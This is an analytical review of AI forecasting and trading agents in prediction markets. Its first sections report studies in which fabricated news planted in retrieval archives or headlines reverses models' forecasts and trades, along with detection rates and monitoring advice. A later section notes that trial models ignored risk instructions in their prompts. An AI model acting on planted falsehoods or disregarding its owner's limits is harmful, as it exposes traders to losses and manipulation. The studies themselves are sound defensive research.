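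This one error would add only 0.0088 to an average score over 100 questions, about half the gap between the best language models and superforecasters in January 2026. But it could ruin a trader. At a price of 9 cents, a trader following the Kelly rule would have lost 6.6% of their wealth on Yes contracts if they believed the chance was 15%, and 94.5% if they believed it was 95%.

When the attackers pushed every forecast away from its original side, five fabricated articles per question worsened the cautious forecaster's average Brier score from 0.184 to 0.372. But these forecasters already overreacted to genuine news (always answering 15% would have scored better, at 0.127), so they were easy to mislead. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be more skeptical.

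### Stronger models with the article in front of them

Zhang and Stadie tested that possibility with five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. They call all five frontier models, although companies usually use "Flash" for their faster, cheaper models. The study used 183 questions about share prices and 308 about sports, politics and economic releases, which came from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi. They paired each question with one false article. For the share-price questions, the article reported an invented event, and the model had to work out what it meant for the price.

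In the first experiment, the researchers placed the false article at the top of the five passages the model read. The article reversed 82% of the opposing forecasts on shares and 74% of those on the prediction-market questions. The rate was higher for politics (88%) and economic releases (83%) than for sports (51%). It varied little between models on the prediction-market questions, from 73% to 77%, but more on shares, from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. So the newer models were no more resistant to the false article than the small ones, at least when it came first.

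Zhang and Stadie used an article about shares only if it had already moved a separate screening model's forecast in the intended direction, which may have raised the figure for shares somewhat. But a real attacker could run the same check, so this selection doesn't make the experiment unrealistic.

To find out whether any additional article would have the same effect, the researchers put a recent genuine article in the same position on a separate set of questions. The genuine article changed the decision in 22% of the share forecasts and 17% of the prediction-market forecasts, compared with 64% and 52% for a false article. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the invented claim accounts for most of the effect. They are right, but the control doesn't show that models respond more strongly to false news than to equally important true news, because only the false articles were written to bear directly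 on the question. If the regulator really had found a safety problem with drug X, a good forecaster should change its forecast sharply.

### When the systems search for themselves

The 82% and 74% apply only if the model reads the article. In the second experiment, Zhang and Stadie added the article to an archive and let each system search as usual. They tested a simple forecaster, which searches once, and their own reconstructions of two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of runs that retrieved the article and the second is the overall reversal rate. The last column shows how often the simple forecaster's answers changed sides when it had not retrieved the article.

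| Subject | Simple forecaster | AIA Forecaster | Grok system | Reversals without the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% | 20% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% | 5% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% | 5% |
| Economic releases | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% | 5% |

The 5% is a single figure for all three prediction-market subjects, and it fits the simple forecaster's results well. In politics, for example, the forecaster had a 33% chance of reading the article and an 88% reversal rate after reading it. The predicted overall reversal rate is therefore 0.33 × 88% + 0.67 × 5%, or about 32%, close to the measured 31%.

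The simple forecaster and the AIA Forecaster reversed their share forecasts at the same rate, but for different reasons. The simple forecaster rarely found the article, and most of its reversals were ordinary variation. The AIA Forecaster found the article in most runs, but averaging makes its answers steadier. When the researchers reran a comparable system, which took the median of eight forecasts, without an article, it reversed only 9% of opposing share forecasts. For the two large systems, 9% is therefore probably a fairer baseline than 20%.

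The large systems find the planted article so often because they search thoroughly, which normally helps them forecast. Ten agents that each write their own queries will together cover most of what the archive holds on a subject.

A retrieval figure of 90% overstates how exposed the large systems are, because it counts a run even if only one agent found the article. When the article was placed in every agent's first search results, the Grok system reversed 93% of its opposing share forecasts. It reversed 41% when its agents ran their own searches, probably because in many runs only a few of the eight forecasts it averages had drawn on the article.

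Genuine coverage can also keep a forecaster from retrieving a false report. Nineteen of the prediction-market questions asked whether a price would be above a certain level on a given date. The simple forecaster retrieved the false article in only 5% of these cases because the archive held many genuine price reports that ranked higher. When the researchers gave the model the article directly, the model reversed 88% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. Forecasts about a little-known drug with few genuine articles would have less of this protection.

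The effect was also weaker for events further away. When researchers placed the article in the simple forecaster's context, it reversed 72% of opposing forecasts on ForecastBench's share questions over 7 days and 54% over 30 days. The Grok system's rate fell from 95% to 39%. Most trading in many prediction-market contracts takes place close to the deadline, so the shorter horizon is probably more relevant.

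It is unclear how far these retrieval rates apply to the open web. The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and a new article is much easier to find there than among everything a commercial search engine indexes. Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84% of the false articles from an archive of millions, so size alone may not be much of an obstacle. But both teams put the articles straight into the archive. On the web, a search engine would have to find the page and rank it highly enough for the agents to see it. Zhang and Stadie did not test this because they would have had to publish fake financial news.

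### New events and invented events

The models in these studies could not look up recent events outside the archive, and their training data ended before those events happened. Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models single passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models answered yes for 98% of the false passages but also for 46% of the genuine ones. The rate for genuine passages ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

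Such a test is little use when false articles are rare. If one passage in a hundred is false, a flagged passage has only about a 2% chance of being false, because the genuine passages that the models flag far outnumber the false ones. The models did much better when the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, picking it 94% of the time. They can evidently tell which passage looks least genuine, but a working forecaster doesn't know how many of its sources are false.

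The models rarely treated the false article as doubtful when they made forecasts. Zhang and Stadie used another language model to review the written reasoning behind each attacked forecast. The simple forecaster gave the invented event as a reason for its forecast in 95% of its answers, and only 6% of the answers included any doubt about whether the event had happened.

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor, the model that reviews the ten agents' work, raised such doubts more often. In 29% of the attacked runs, it mentioned that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. This almost never changed the result, because doubt about a source seldom gives the supervisor the high confidence it needs to overrule the agents. With the article placed in context, the supervisor replaced the agents' average forecast in 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor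 replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast toward the false article, which its own second round of searching had also found.

### Two false articles that contradict each other

An attacker might prefer to make a forecaster uncertain, so that its owner stops trading on a question. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 questions about shares, using pairs of false articles that argued for opposite outcomes. A cautious forecast would be a sensible response to conflicting articles.

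With the clean archive, 68% of the simple forecasters' answers predicted a price change too small to act on. With both false articles in context, only 31% did, and the typical predicted change was almost twice as large. One model first predicted that Texas Instruments shares would rise 0.6% in five days. Given false reports of a large supply contract and an antitrust lawsuit, it predicted a 4% rise when the contract report came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit report did. Order usually mattered less than in this example, and the content of the articles largely determined which one the model followed.

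The models' reasoning mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 answers hedged on the direction. The AIA Forecaster did somewhat better because some of its agents followed one article and some the other, so their forecasts partly cancelled out. Even so, it made more forecasts large enough to act on than it had with the clean archive.

This attack may be worse for a trader than uncertainty. An uncertain forecaster would stay out of the market, but these systems would have bet according to whichever of two invented stories the model weighted more heavily.

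### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

On the 183 share questions, the attack didn't lower the forecasting system's accuracy, so an owner watching for a drop would not have noticed it. The attacked forecasts got the direction right 52% of the time and the clean ones 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The average combines two large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the false article argued for what turned out to be the wrong direction, and rose from 46% to 86% when it argued for the right one. If the attacker's direction is right with probability h, and the forecaster follows it with probability f whether or not it is right, the forecaster is right with probability hf + (1 − h)(1 − f). When h is one half, this equals one half for any value of f. Short-term share price movements are close to a coin toss, and the attackers were right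 about half the time, so even a forecaster that always followed them would have kept its average accuracy.

Fabricated news can even improve a forecaster's score, which would mislead anyone who looked only at the score. In Lu and Zhang's tests, only 15% of the questions resolved Yes, so an attacker who always argued for No was usually right. Five fabricated articles arguing for No on each question reversed 65% of the cautious forecaster's Yes-leaning forecasts but slightly improved its Brier score, from 0.184 to 0.177. The simplest forecaster's score improved from 0.250 to 0.217.

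A drop in accuracy can sometimes reveal an attack. An attacker who wants to profit from a prediction market needs the forecaster to make mistakes, and will often push its forecast away from the side the market favors. Because the favorite usually wins, a system that followed many such attacks would become noticeably less accurate. But one successful attack on a question with a lot of money at stake would hardly change the system's average accuracy. Zhang and Stadie therefore recommend monitoring the retrieved passages instead of the forecasts.

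### Trading agents and false headlines

A changed forecast does harm only if somebody acts on it. Several researchers have tested agents that trade directly on news, but these agents traded shares or bitcoin rather than event contracts, so the results are only indirect evidence about prediction markets.

Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini that reads prices, technical indicators and news about a company and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one false item to the news and counted an attack as successful if the decision or the size of the order changed. Across 15 US shares, false information changed 62% of decisions, while text that tried to give the agent new instructions changed 14%. Two short false reports about company executives changed the decision for every share in every run. Without an added item, none of 150 repeated runs produced a different decision,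 so random variation doesn't explain the result. However, Wang and Saxena didn't test a neutral item, and they accept that adding any block of text might have had some effect.

The false news had no measured effect on agents that already held the shares, but only because they had already decided to sell. A more cautious trading mode roughly halved the success rate. The agents mostly ignored false reports that named a different company, so they did check which company the news was about, but not whether it was true.

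In one test, removing the named source or the urgent tone from a false report reduced its success rate from 100% to zero. Wang and Saxena contrast this with Lu and Zhang's finding that the publisher made no difference, and suggest that trading agents respond to signs of credibility that forecasters ignore. But Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's label, whereas Wang and Saxena changed the wording of the report. The drop to zero also comes from one claim about one company, with five runs per version, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

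More capable models gave mixed results. On the five strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases, GPT-4o in 44% and GPT-4o-mini in 65%. On the invented news reports alone, GPT-5 changed its decision in 43% of cases, GPT-4o in 93% and GPT-4o-mini in 100%. GPT-5 lost this advantage because fake technical indicators misled it more easily. The test covered only five shares, and the false item was labelled as adversarial, which can make a model look safer than it is. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all the labelled items but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines.

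The financial damage was less consistent than the changed decisions, because the attacker controlled the agent's trades but not the share prices that determined whether they made money. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six shares by an agent that started with $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A sustained campaign of false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because one share rose sharply. A campaign of false bad news cost it $309 on average.

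*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with an agent that traded bitcoin on 60 days in spring 2023. The attacker was stronger than one who can only publish, because it could also learn from the agent's past decisions and alter its prompt. Most of its false articles were genuine news with small changes. Although 69% of the items the agent retrieved were false, its decision changed on only 16 of the 60 days. Its return fell only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%, and three other attack methods raised it to between 40% and 53%. With one asset and such a short period, a few lucky trades can outweigh any harm, so the changed decisions are better evidence of the attack's effect than the returns.

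The 27% figure is much lower than Wang and Saxena's 62%, perhaps because a slightly altered news story gives an agent less reason to trade than an invented arrest or resignation. Liu and colleagues' agent could also draw on a memory of earlier news and results. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

A single day's false news can be expensive if it comes at the wrong moment. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) simulated 14 months of trading by a system that combines price forecasts with a language model's reading of headlines. They altered the headlines on only one day, in ways a human reader could not see, and reduced the annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The average loss was about 3.5%. The attacker must be able to alter a headline before the trading system reads it, as a dishonest editor could, so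 the result is weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve by publishing an article. The system still made a profit after the attack, and Rizvani and colleagues write that its owners would probably not have noticed the loss.

Good results can hide manipulation in other ways. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed coordinated false news stories to two agents, one that adapts its strategy to the news and one that follows a fixed procedure, while leaving the price data unchanged. The adaptive agent overreacted to the invented crises and breakthroughs and lost most of its lead over the market benchmark. The false stories also influenced the other agent's decisions, but its returns stayed stable because the fixed procedure limited the damage. An owner who removed those limits because the agent seemed reliable would have exposed it to the same losses.

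## How agents turn forecasts into trades, and what they earn

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money in eight weeks. Some much smaller trials ended in profit. Good forecasts help, but an agent can be more accurate than the market price and still lose money because its bets are the wrong size or cost too much to place.

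### From a 50% forecast to an order

Suppose an agent puts the chance of drug X's approval at p = 50% while a Yes contract trades at m = 40 cents. Its expected profit per contract is p − m − c, where c is the fee. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) models Kalshi's fee per contract as 7% × m(1 − m) for an order that trades at once and a quarter of that for a limit order that waits for a taker. At 40 cents, the fees are 1.7 and 0.4 cents, so the agent expects to make 8.3 cents per contract if it buys at once.

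The agent then uses the Kelly rule to set its stake. If it bets a fraction f of its wealth, it gains f(1 − m)/m when the drug is approved and loses f when it isn't. Its average growth rate is therefore p ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = (p − m)/(1 − m). For drug X that is 0.10/0.60, or one-sixth, so an agent with $1,000 would spend $167 on 417 contracts. If it counted the fee as part of the price, it would spend about $143.

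If the true chance is 38%, each contract loses 2 cents on average, or 3.7 cents with the fee, so the agent's expected loss on its 417 contracts is about $8, or $15 with the fee. The Kelly formula treats the forecast as the true probability, and an agent that kept overestimating the chance by this much would lose about 2.8% of its wealth per bet in the long run, even without fees. Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount would cut that loss to 0.3%. If the 50% forecast were right, the smaller stake would still achieve 44% of the growth rate of the full Kelly stake.

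*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Raven-Agent, which was built for Polymarket and uses quarter-Kelly stakes. The system ranks contracts by their expected return per month, (p/m − 1) × 30/T, where T is the number of days until the contract resolves. With 100 days to go, drug X's expected return of 25% comes to 7.5% a month, so a contract with an expected return of 5% in ten days (15% a month) would rank higher. Ordinary program code, which the language model can't override, then limits the stake per trade, per event and overall, and stops new bets after heavy losses. According to Wang and colleagues, the models in the Prediction Arena trial often ignored the advice about risk in their prompts, and only the limits in the code held.

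### Why a good Brier score may not pay

An agent rarely gets the price shown on the screen. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. A large order also uses up the cheapest offers. If sellers offer 100 drug X contracts at 41 cents, 150 at 43 and the rest at 46, the agent pays an average of 43.7 cents for its 417 contracts and loses more than a third of its 10-cent advantage before the fee. Many markets are thinly traded. About 70% of Polymarket's closed markets never reached $10,000 in total trading, according to a CNBC analysis cited in Money.bg's *Пазарите за прогнози привличат все повече инвеститори*.

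An agent also trades mostly where it disagrees with the price, which is where it is most likely to be wrong. *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes an agent that the political scientist Andy Hall built over the 2025 winter holidays. The agent searched for news on Kalshi's political contracts and ranked the contracts by the gap between its forecast and the price. The top-ranked bet, one of the agent's worst mistakes, was on the Republicans winning both the House and the Senate in 2026. The market priced it at 20% and the agent at 52.9%. The agent had reasoned as if the elections were already over.

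A trader can allow for such errors by moving the forecast toward the market price. Alur and colleagues' mix of one-third forecast and two-thirds price lowers the 50% forecast for drug X to 43.3%. An agent that buys at 41 cents can then expect to earn 0.6 cents per contract after the fee, but at 42 cents it should expect a small loss.

An agent's counterparties may know more than it does, or know it sooner. A standing offer to buy Yes at 40 cents is most likely to find a seller just after bad news about the drug. An investor's analysis on ChainCatcher points out that sports bots react to events on the field well before customers who watch a live stream with a 30-second delay. On Kalshi, most ordinary users end up trading against professionals, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). Jump Trading and Susquehanna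 are active in prediction markets, but Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* that most trading firms are holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal doubts.

Even without any of these costs, an accurate forecaster can lose money by betting the wrong amounts. Suppose an agent correctly estimates a 60% chance for an event priced at 50 cents, but also gives a 9% chance to an event priced at 1 cent that can't happen. Its expected Brier score across the two is 0.124, slightly better than the market's 0.125. With $1,000 available for each bet, an agent following the Kelly rule stakes $200 on the first contract, for an expected profit of $40, and $81 on the second, which it is certain to lose. Its expected net loss is $41.

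Gu and colleagues prove that another rule avoids this problem. For a Yes/No contract, the version based on the Brier score buys a number of contracts proportional to p − m, or No contracts if p is below m. If the outcome is o (1 or 0), the profit on p − m contracts is

(p − m)(o − m) = ½[(o − m)² − (o − p)² + (p − m)²].

The first two terms in the brackets are the squared errors of the market and the forecaster. An agent whose Brier score beats the market's over a set of contracts therefore makes money on them, before trading costs. In the example, the agent would buy 100 of the first contract and 80 of the second, for an expected profit of $9.20. The last term can't be negative, so an agent that is slightly less accurate than the market can also profit if it disagrees with the market enough. Gu and colleagues show that essentially no other rule guarantees a profit whenever the agent is more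 accurate than the market. But the agent's owner can only find out afterward whether it was more accurate.

### Tests on recorded prices

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, using the buying and selling prices at the time of each forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 39% on the money staked, Claude Fable 5 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. One version of GPT-5.5 returned 17% even though its forecasts were less accurate than the market's. With full Kelly stakes, the same forecasts from Gemini and Claude lost the entire budget.

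These are the best results, and most of the models lost money. The simulation assumed that the agents' orders never moved the price, which favors the agents in thinly traded markets. One member of the team works for Kalshi's research arm. The comparison between betting rules is more convincing than the size of the returns, because every rule used the same forecasts and had the same advantages.

Arora and Malpani's benchmark accounts for trading costs more strictly. It replays the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026 (the bitcoin price, the temperature in New York and two American football contests), charges fees and puts limit orders in a queue. The agent, built on the small model GPT-4.1 nano, started each event with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes. It lost 2.8% overall, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. A simple strategy of betting that prices would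 return to their recent average made 1.7%, nearly all of it on bitcoin.

The language model lost far more than the random program, mainly because it traded more. It bought and sold 2,077 contracts and lost 5.3 cents on each, while the random program traded 83 and lost 6.2 cents on each. These results show how expensive frequent trading is for an agent without an advantage, but one weak model trading on four events is too little evidence to tell what better agents would earn.

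Wang and colleagues replayed one set of Polymarket forecasts under five trading rules. Betting $10 on every contract that looked too cheap lost 10.7%. Setting the dollar stake in proportion to p − m lost 55.5%. This rule puts more weight on long shots than Gu and colleagues' rule, which sets the number of contracts instead, because a dollar stake buys more contracts when the price is low. Raven-Agent's filters reduced the loss to 4.7% with $10 stakes and, with its quarter-Kelly stakes, produced a gain of 15.9%, or $131.

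A few lucky large bets could account for that whole gain, because there were only 42 trades, and some were still open and valued at the market price. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, and those that passed the filters scored 0.258. Better forecasts don't guarantee better returns. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training made an agent's predictions more accurate but its returns worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

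### Trials with real money

| Agent | Market and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, $10,000 each | Kalshi, 57 days, January–March 2026 | −16.0% to −30.8% |
| Gemini 3 with Gu and colleagues' rule, $200 | Kalshi, 26 days, April–May 2026 | +80.3% |
| Raven-Agent | Polymarket, 20 predictions | +$53.92 |
| Hall's agent, with Hall approving the trade | Kalshi, one trade, December 2025 | about +60% |

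In the Prediction Arena trial, the models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in 29 series of markets that the researchers chose. The models made 2,916 trades. Those whose first trade in a market was more often right tended to do better, but those that searched more did not.

The same models traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks, where they could pick any market, and lost only 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues put the average loss on Kalshi over those weeks at 22.6%. Choosing their own markets may have helped the models, but they also had less chance to lose money on Polymarket because they traded about a third as often there, and one didn't trade at all.

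Gu and colleagues' agent turned $200 into $360.67. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The agent paid $26 in fees, equal to 13% of its starting money, and only 236 of its 396 orders went through. The trial shows that the rule can make money after real trading costs on a small scale. An account with $10,000 would need offers 50 times as large at the same prices, which many markets don't have.

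Hall's one trade was a bet that the Trump administration would not release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein by 28 December. He bought No at 50 cents and sold it above 80. He says that one trade proves nothing, but his account also shows how much an agent can cost to run. Having Anthropic's Opus 4.5 analyse all 675 active contracts twice a day could cost thousands of dollars a month, so he used a cheap model to screen them and Opus only for the 25 most promising. An agent with a few hundred dollars at stake could easily spend more on analysis than it earns.

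### How much trading is automated

Anyone can read Polymarket's trades on the blockchain, but the record doesn't show whether a person or a program placed them, so analysts have to infer this from behavior. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* examined the timing of 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets, up to August 2026. About 0.5% of the wallets placed orders in every hour of the day, and these wallets made more than 60% of the trades. A Bloomberg analysis, summarised in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, classed 5% of wallets as bots and attributed 75% of trading volume to them.

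Bots' share of trading depends on the type of contract. Dune's *polymarket fast markets* reports that in markets that last five minutes, 6,189 bot addresses made 56 million trades, about 9,000 each, while 43,898 casual addresses made about four each. Bots account for 45% of the volume in hourly markets and 31% in daily and weekly ones, according to a repost of Dune's analysis on MEXC. Those shares are well below Bloomberg's 75%, perhaps because the two analyses classify wallets differently.

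Counts of bots probably miss some bots and include some people. A bot that runs only during football matches would pass Bitquery's test as a person. Dune notes that people who trade with one tap in a chat app look just like bots, and 231 outside services connect their users to Polymarket. Trade size doesn't help tell them apart, since bots in the fast markets average $6 to $7 per trade and Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user's average trade was $6.50. The number of trades is a better sign, since that typical user made only 46 in six weeks.

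Programs probably place most of Polymarket's trades. The same may not be true of Kalshi, which had 80.5% of all prediction-market trading in one week of September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

Most of these programs are probably not language-model agents. A program that makes thousands of trades in five-minute markets needs a price feed and a fixed rule, and a language model would be slow and expensive. Jeff (2026), in *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots*, reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable Polymarket wallets are bots, but concludes that AI has not yet taken over. He writes for an investment firm, and the classification came from a leaderboard, so the count is rough. None of the live trials of language models earned nearly as much as those wallets.

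### Arbitrage by arithmetic

Traders can use arbitrage to profit without a forecast. If Yes on drug X costs 38 cents and No costs 59, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents and receives a dollar whatever the regulator decides. This also works in markets with several outcomes. In a race between three candidates, two of the three No contracts must pay a dollar each, so buying all three for less than $2 guarantees a profit.

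Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such trades in the Polymarket contracts that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. About 41% of the contracts offered at least one opportunity. Traders took an estimated $39.6 million:

| Type of arbitrage | Profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No on the same contract | $10.6 million |
| No on several outcomes of one market | $17.3 million |
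| Yes on several outcomes of one market | $11.7 million |
| Linked contracts in different markets | $0.1 million |

The top ten accounts made $8.2 million of this, and the top account made $2 million in 4,049 transactions. Saguillo and colleagues describe the activity of some large accounts as "bot-like".

The total probably overstates riskless profit, because the researchers treated all of an account's purchases within about an hour as one trade. Someone who bought Yes at 30 cents and then, after good news, No at 60 cents would count as an arbitrageur, although the first purchase was an ordinary bet. The study deducted no fees, because Polymarket didn't charge any on trades until January 2026. At the Kalshi rates in Arora and Malpani's benchmark, fees on the two drug X contracts would be 3.3 cents, more than the 3-cent profit.

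The last row of the table shows the only type of arbitrage that requires reading the markets' text. To find linked markets, such as one on the winner of an election and another on the margin, Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election. The model marked 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check cut these to 374, and a manual check cut them to 13. Traders had made money on five of the 13. So in that year, nearly all the arbitrage profit came from adding up prices, which simple bots do well, and very little came from linked markets, where a language model might have an advantage.

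### Do agents make prices better?

Agents could improve the prices of contracts that people neglect. Hall found his agent's analysis about as insightful as an ordinary person's, but it could cover far more contracts than anyone would have time to read. But the incentive is weak. Bots already account for over 80% of volume in Polymarket's markets below $10,000, according to figures from the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, also reported by Money.bg. They earned only about $1.2 million there between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with $35.1 million in markets above $10 million. Their profits come from the trading itself, so much of this activity may add no new information about the events. Arbitrage makes prices consistent with each other, for example by making the prices of three candidates add up to a dollar, but all three prices can still be wrong.

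Similar agents may also make similar mistakes. If traders follow the Kelly rule, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose n equally rich agents make errors with standard deviation s, and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The error in their average then has standard deviation s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 100 agents and typical errors of 12 points, this is 1.2 points if the errors are independent and 8.5 points if the correlation is 0.5. Adding more agents of the same kind would hardly reduce the 8.5. (Panels of models that resolve contracts face the same difficulty.)

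A shared mistake can also move the price. Say the traders in the drug X market have $30,000 in total, and all of them put the chance of approval at 40%. If one agent with $1,000 misreads an article and raises its forecast to 70%, the price rises to 41 cents. If ten such agents use the same model and make the same mistake, the price rises to 50 cents. This can happen without anyone intending it, although a manipulator could exploit it.

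It is unclear how similarly agents trade in practice. Zhang and Stadie's false articles misled models from five companies about equally often on prediction-market questions, so different models can share a weakness. But the six models in the Prediction Arena trial made anywhere from 129 to 886 trades each on Kalshi, even though they had the same prompt and search tool. When Hall asked three models about the Epstein documents, they first answered 12%, 32% and 60%. After reading each other's arguments, they answered 18%, 12% and 48%, somewhat closer together but still far apart.

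A bigger concern is many agents running on the same model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a platform where 3,505 customers funded agents that traded cryptocurrencies for three weeks, all using Qwen3-235B. Customers could write their own strategies, which would add some variety, but the agents showed no ability to predict the direction of prices. Adding many such agents to a prediction market would greatly increase trading but add hardly any information.

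Losses should limit the damage over time. A Kelly trader who gives an event probability p when the market price is m ends up with p/m times their starting wealth if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) times if it doesn't. The agents that gave drug X a 50% chance of approval when the price was 40 cents would lose 17% of their money if the regulator refused approval, so their beliefs would have less effect on the price in the next market. This correction fails if their owners top up the accounts.

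## Price manipulation, sham trading and collusion by automated traders

A trader who is willing to lose money can push a contract's price away from its fair value, and large bets have moved prices on Polymarket. Someone might want a high price for a contract on drug X because they own shares in the company, or because forecasting agents treat the price as evidence. Automated traders can also inflate a market's volume by trading with themselves. By one estimate, such sham trades made up nearly 60% of Polymarket's volume at their peak. In experiments, automated traders have learned to keep prices high without agreeing to, but nobody appears to have shown this in a real prediction market.

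### Pushing the price of a thin market

On Polymarket, the largest 1% of events account for 64% of trading volume and the largest 1% of wallets for 79%, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Most contracts therefore attract little money, and a single account can move the price even in busy ones. In 2024, a French trader's $45 million in bets on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so the bets may have improved the forecast. A jump in the price doesn't show whether the buyer is manipulating the market or has better information.

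Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, built a computer model of an election market to find out how much money a manipulator would need. In this Oxford-led study, 100 simulated traders, each with $100 to $1,000, trade for 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Each trader gets a noisy reading of the contract's true value, which drifts at random.
2. The trader's new estimate is (1 − s) times this reading plus s times the old estimate, where s measures stubbornness and averages 0.3.
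3. The trader places the order that maximises expected utility, given the estimate, the price, and the trader's money and attitude to risk.
4. The model matches orders at random, then raises the price if there was more demand than supply and lowers it if there was less.

The researchers then added a "whale", a very rich trader who always valued the contract at 60 cents when it was worth about 50. The whale needed roughly 40% of all the money in the market, or 67 times the other traders' average budget, to cause a meaningful error.

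This result is only partly reassuring, because the whale's opinion was fairly moderate. Smart and colleagues also show that the price settles at the average belief weighted by wealth, as it does with Kelly traders. If the whale has a share ρ of the money and values the contract at W, and everyone else on average values it correctly at v, the price error is ρ(W − v). A whale with 40% of the money and a 10-cent bias shifts the price by only 4 cents. A manipulator who will pay almost any price needs much less money to have the same effect.

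Suppose the other traders in the drug X market have $30,000 between them and correctly put the chance of approval at 40%. A manipulator with $7,500, a fifth of the new total, trades as if the chance were 90%. The price rises to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 cents. The manipulator spends $6,000 on 12,000 contracts that are worth 40 cents each, for an expected loss of $1,200. The manipulator still profits on average if the higher price brings in more than $1,200 elsewhere.

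The distortion lasts longer if the other traders herd, which in the model means giving weight h to the market price and 1 − h to their own estimate. Errors fade as long as h + (1 − h)s is below 1, but more slowly the closer it is to 1. In simulations where a whale had 30% of the money, small and moderate herding made little difference. When everyone copied the price (h = 1), the error faded more slowly and the price oscillated, because nobody was bringing in outside information. Stubborn traders have a similar effect because they take longer to act on new information, but the model's price became much less accurate only when average stubbornness exceeded about 0.8.

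Herding can also make the distortion larger, and some forecasting agents are designed to herd. Alur and colleagues, for example, combine two-thirds market price with one-third forecast. If all the other drug X traders used this mix, the formula implies that the same $7,500 would push the price to about 61 cents instead of 50. The mix makes each agent more accurate on its own, but its widespread use would make the market easier to manipulate.

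The model is too simple to give reliable thresholds for real markets. It treats a candidate's current public support as the correct price, although a candidate with 52% support may have a much better than 52% chance of winning. It has no gap between buying and selling prices, and no new traders arrive when the price looks wrong. Even without a whale, its price missed the true value by 7 to 30 cents on average, depending on the settings. The link between a manipulator's share of the money and the size of the price error is more convincing than the 40% figure, because it follows from how traders size their bets.

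### Do manipulators subsidise better forecasts?

The classic reply, associated with the economist Robin Hanson, is that manipulators pay other people to correct them. The drug X manipulator expects to lose $1,200 to the traders who sell at 50 cents. This gives those traders a reason to study the drug and bring more money, so the market could even end up more accurate. In the Oxford-led model, the typical return of well-informed traders rose when a whale was present, which supports part of the argument.

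Some experiments support it too. In 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in which some participants had an incentive to distort the price. The prices were no less accurate, because the other participants adjusted the offers they would accept. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The odds moved visibly, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero.

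The strongest evidence that manipulation can have lasting effects on prices comes from Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, who made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money platform, and tracked the prices afterward. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with an outside source of probabilities, were harder to manipulate. Traders have less reason to correct a price when they are using play money, so real-money markets may recover faster. Still, the experiment included many neglected markets, where a manipulator can afford to move the price.

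The subsidy works only if informed traders notice the wrong price and find it worth correcting. At Kalshi's rates, fees would take about $210 of the $1,200 in the drug X example, and the traders would have to lock up their money until the decision. They also can't rule out that the buyer knows more than they do. The argument fails altogether if the manipulator can influence the result that settles the contract, a problem that *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines in Polymarket's short-term crypto contracts.

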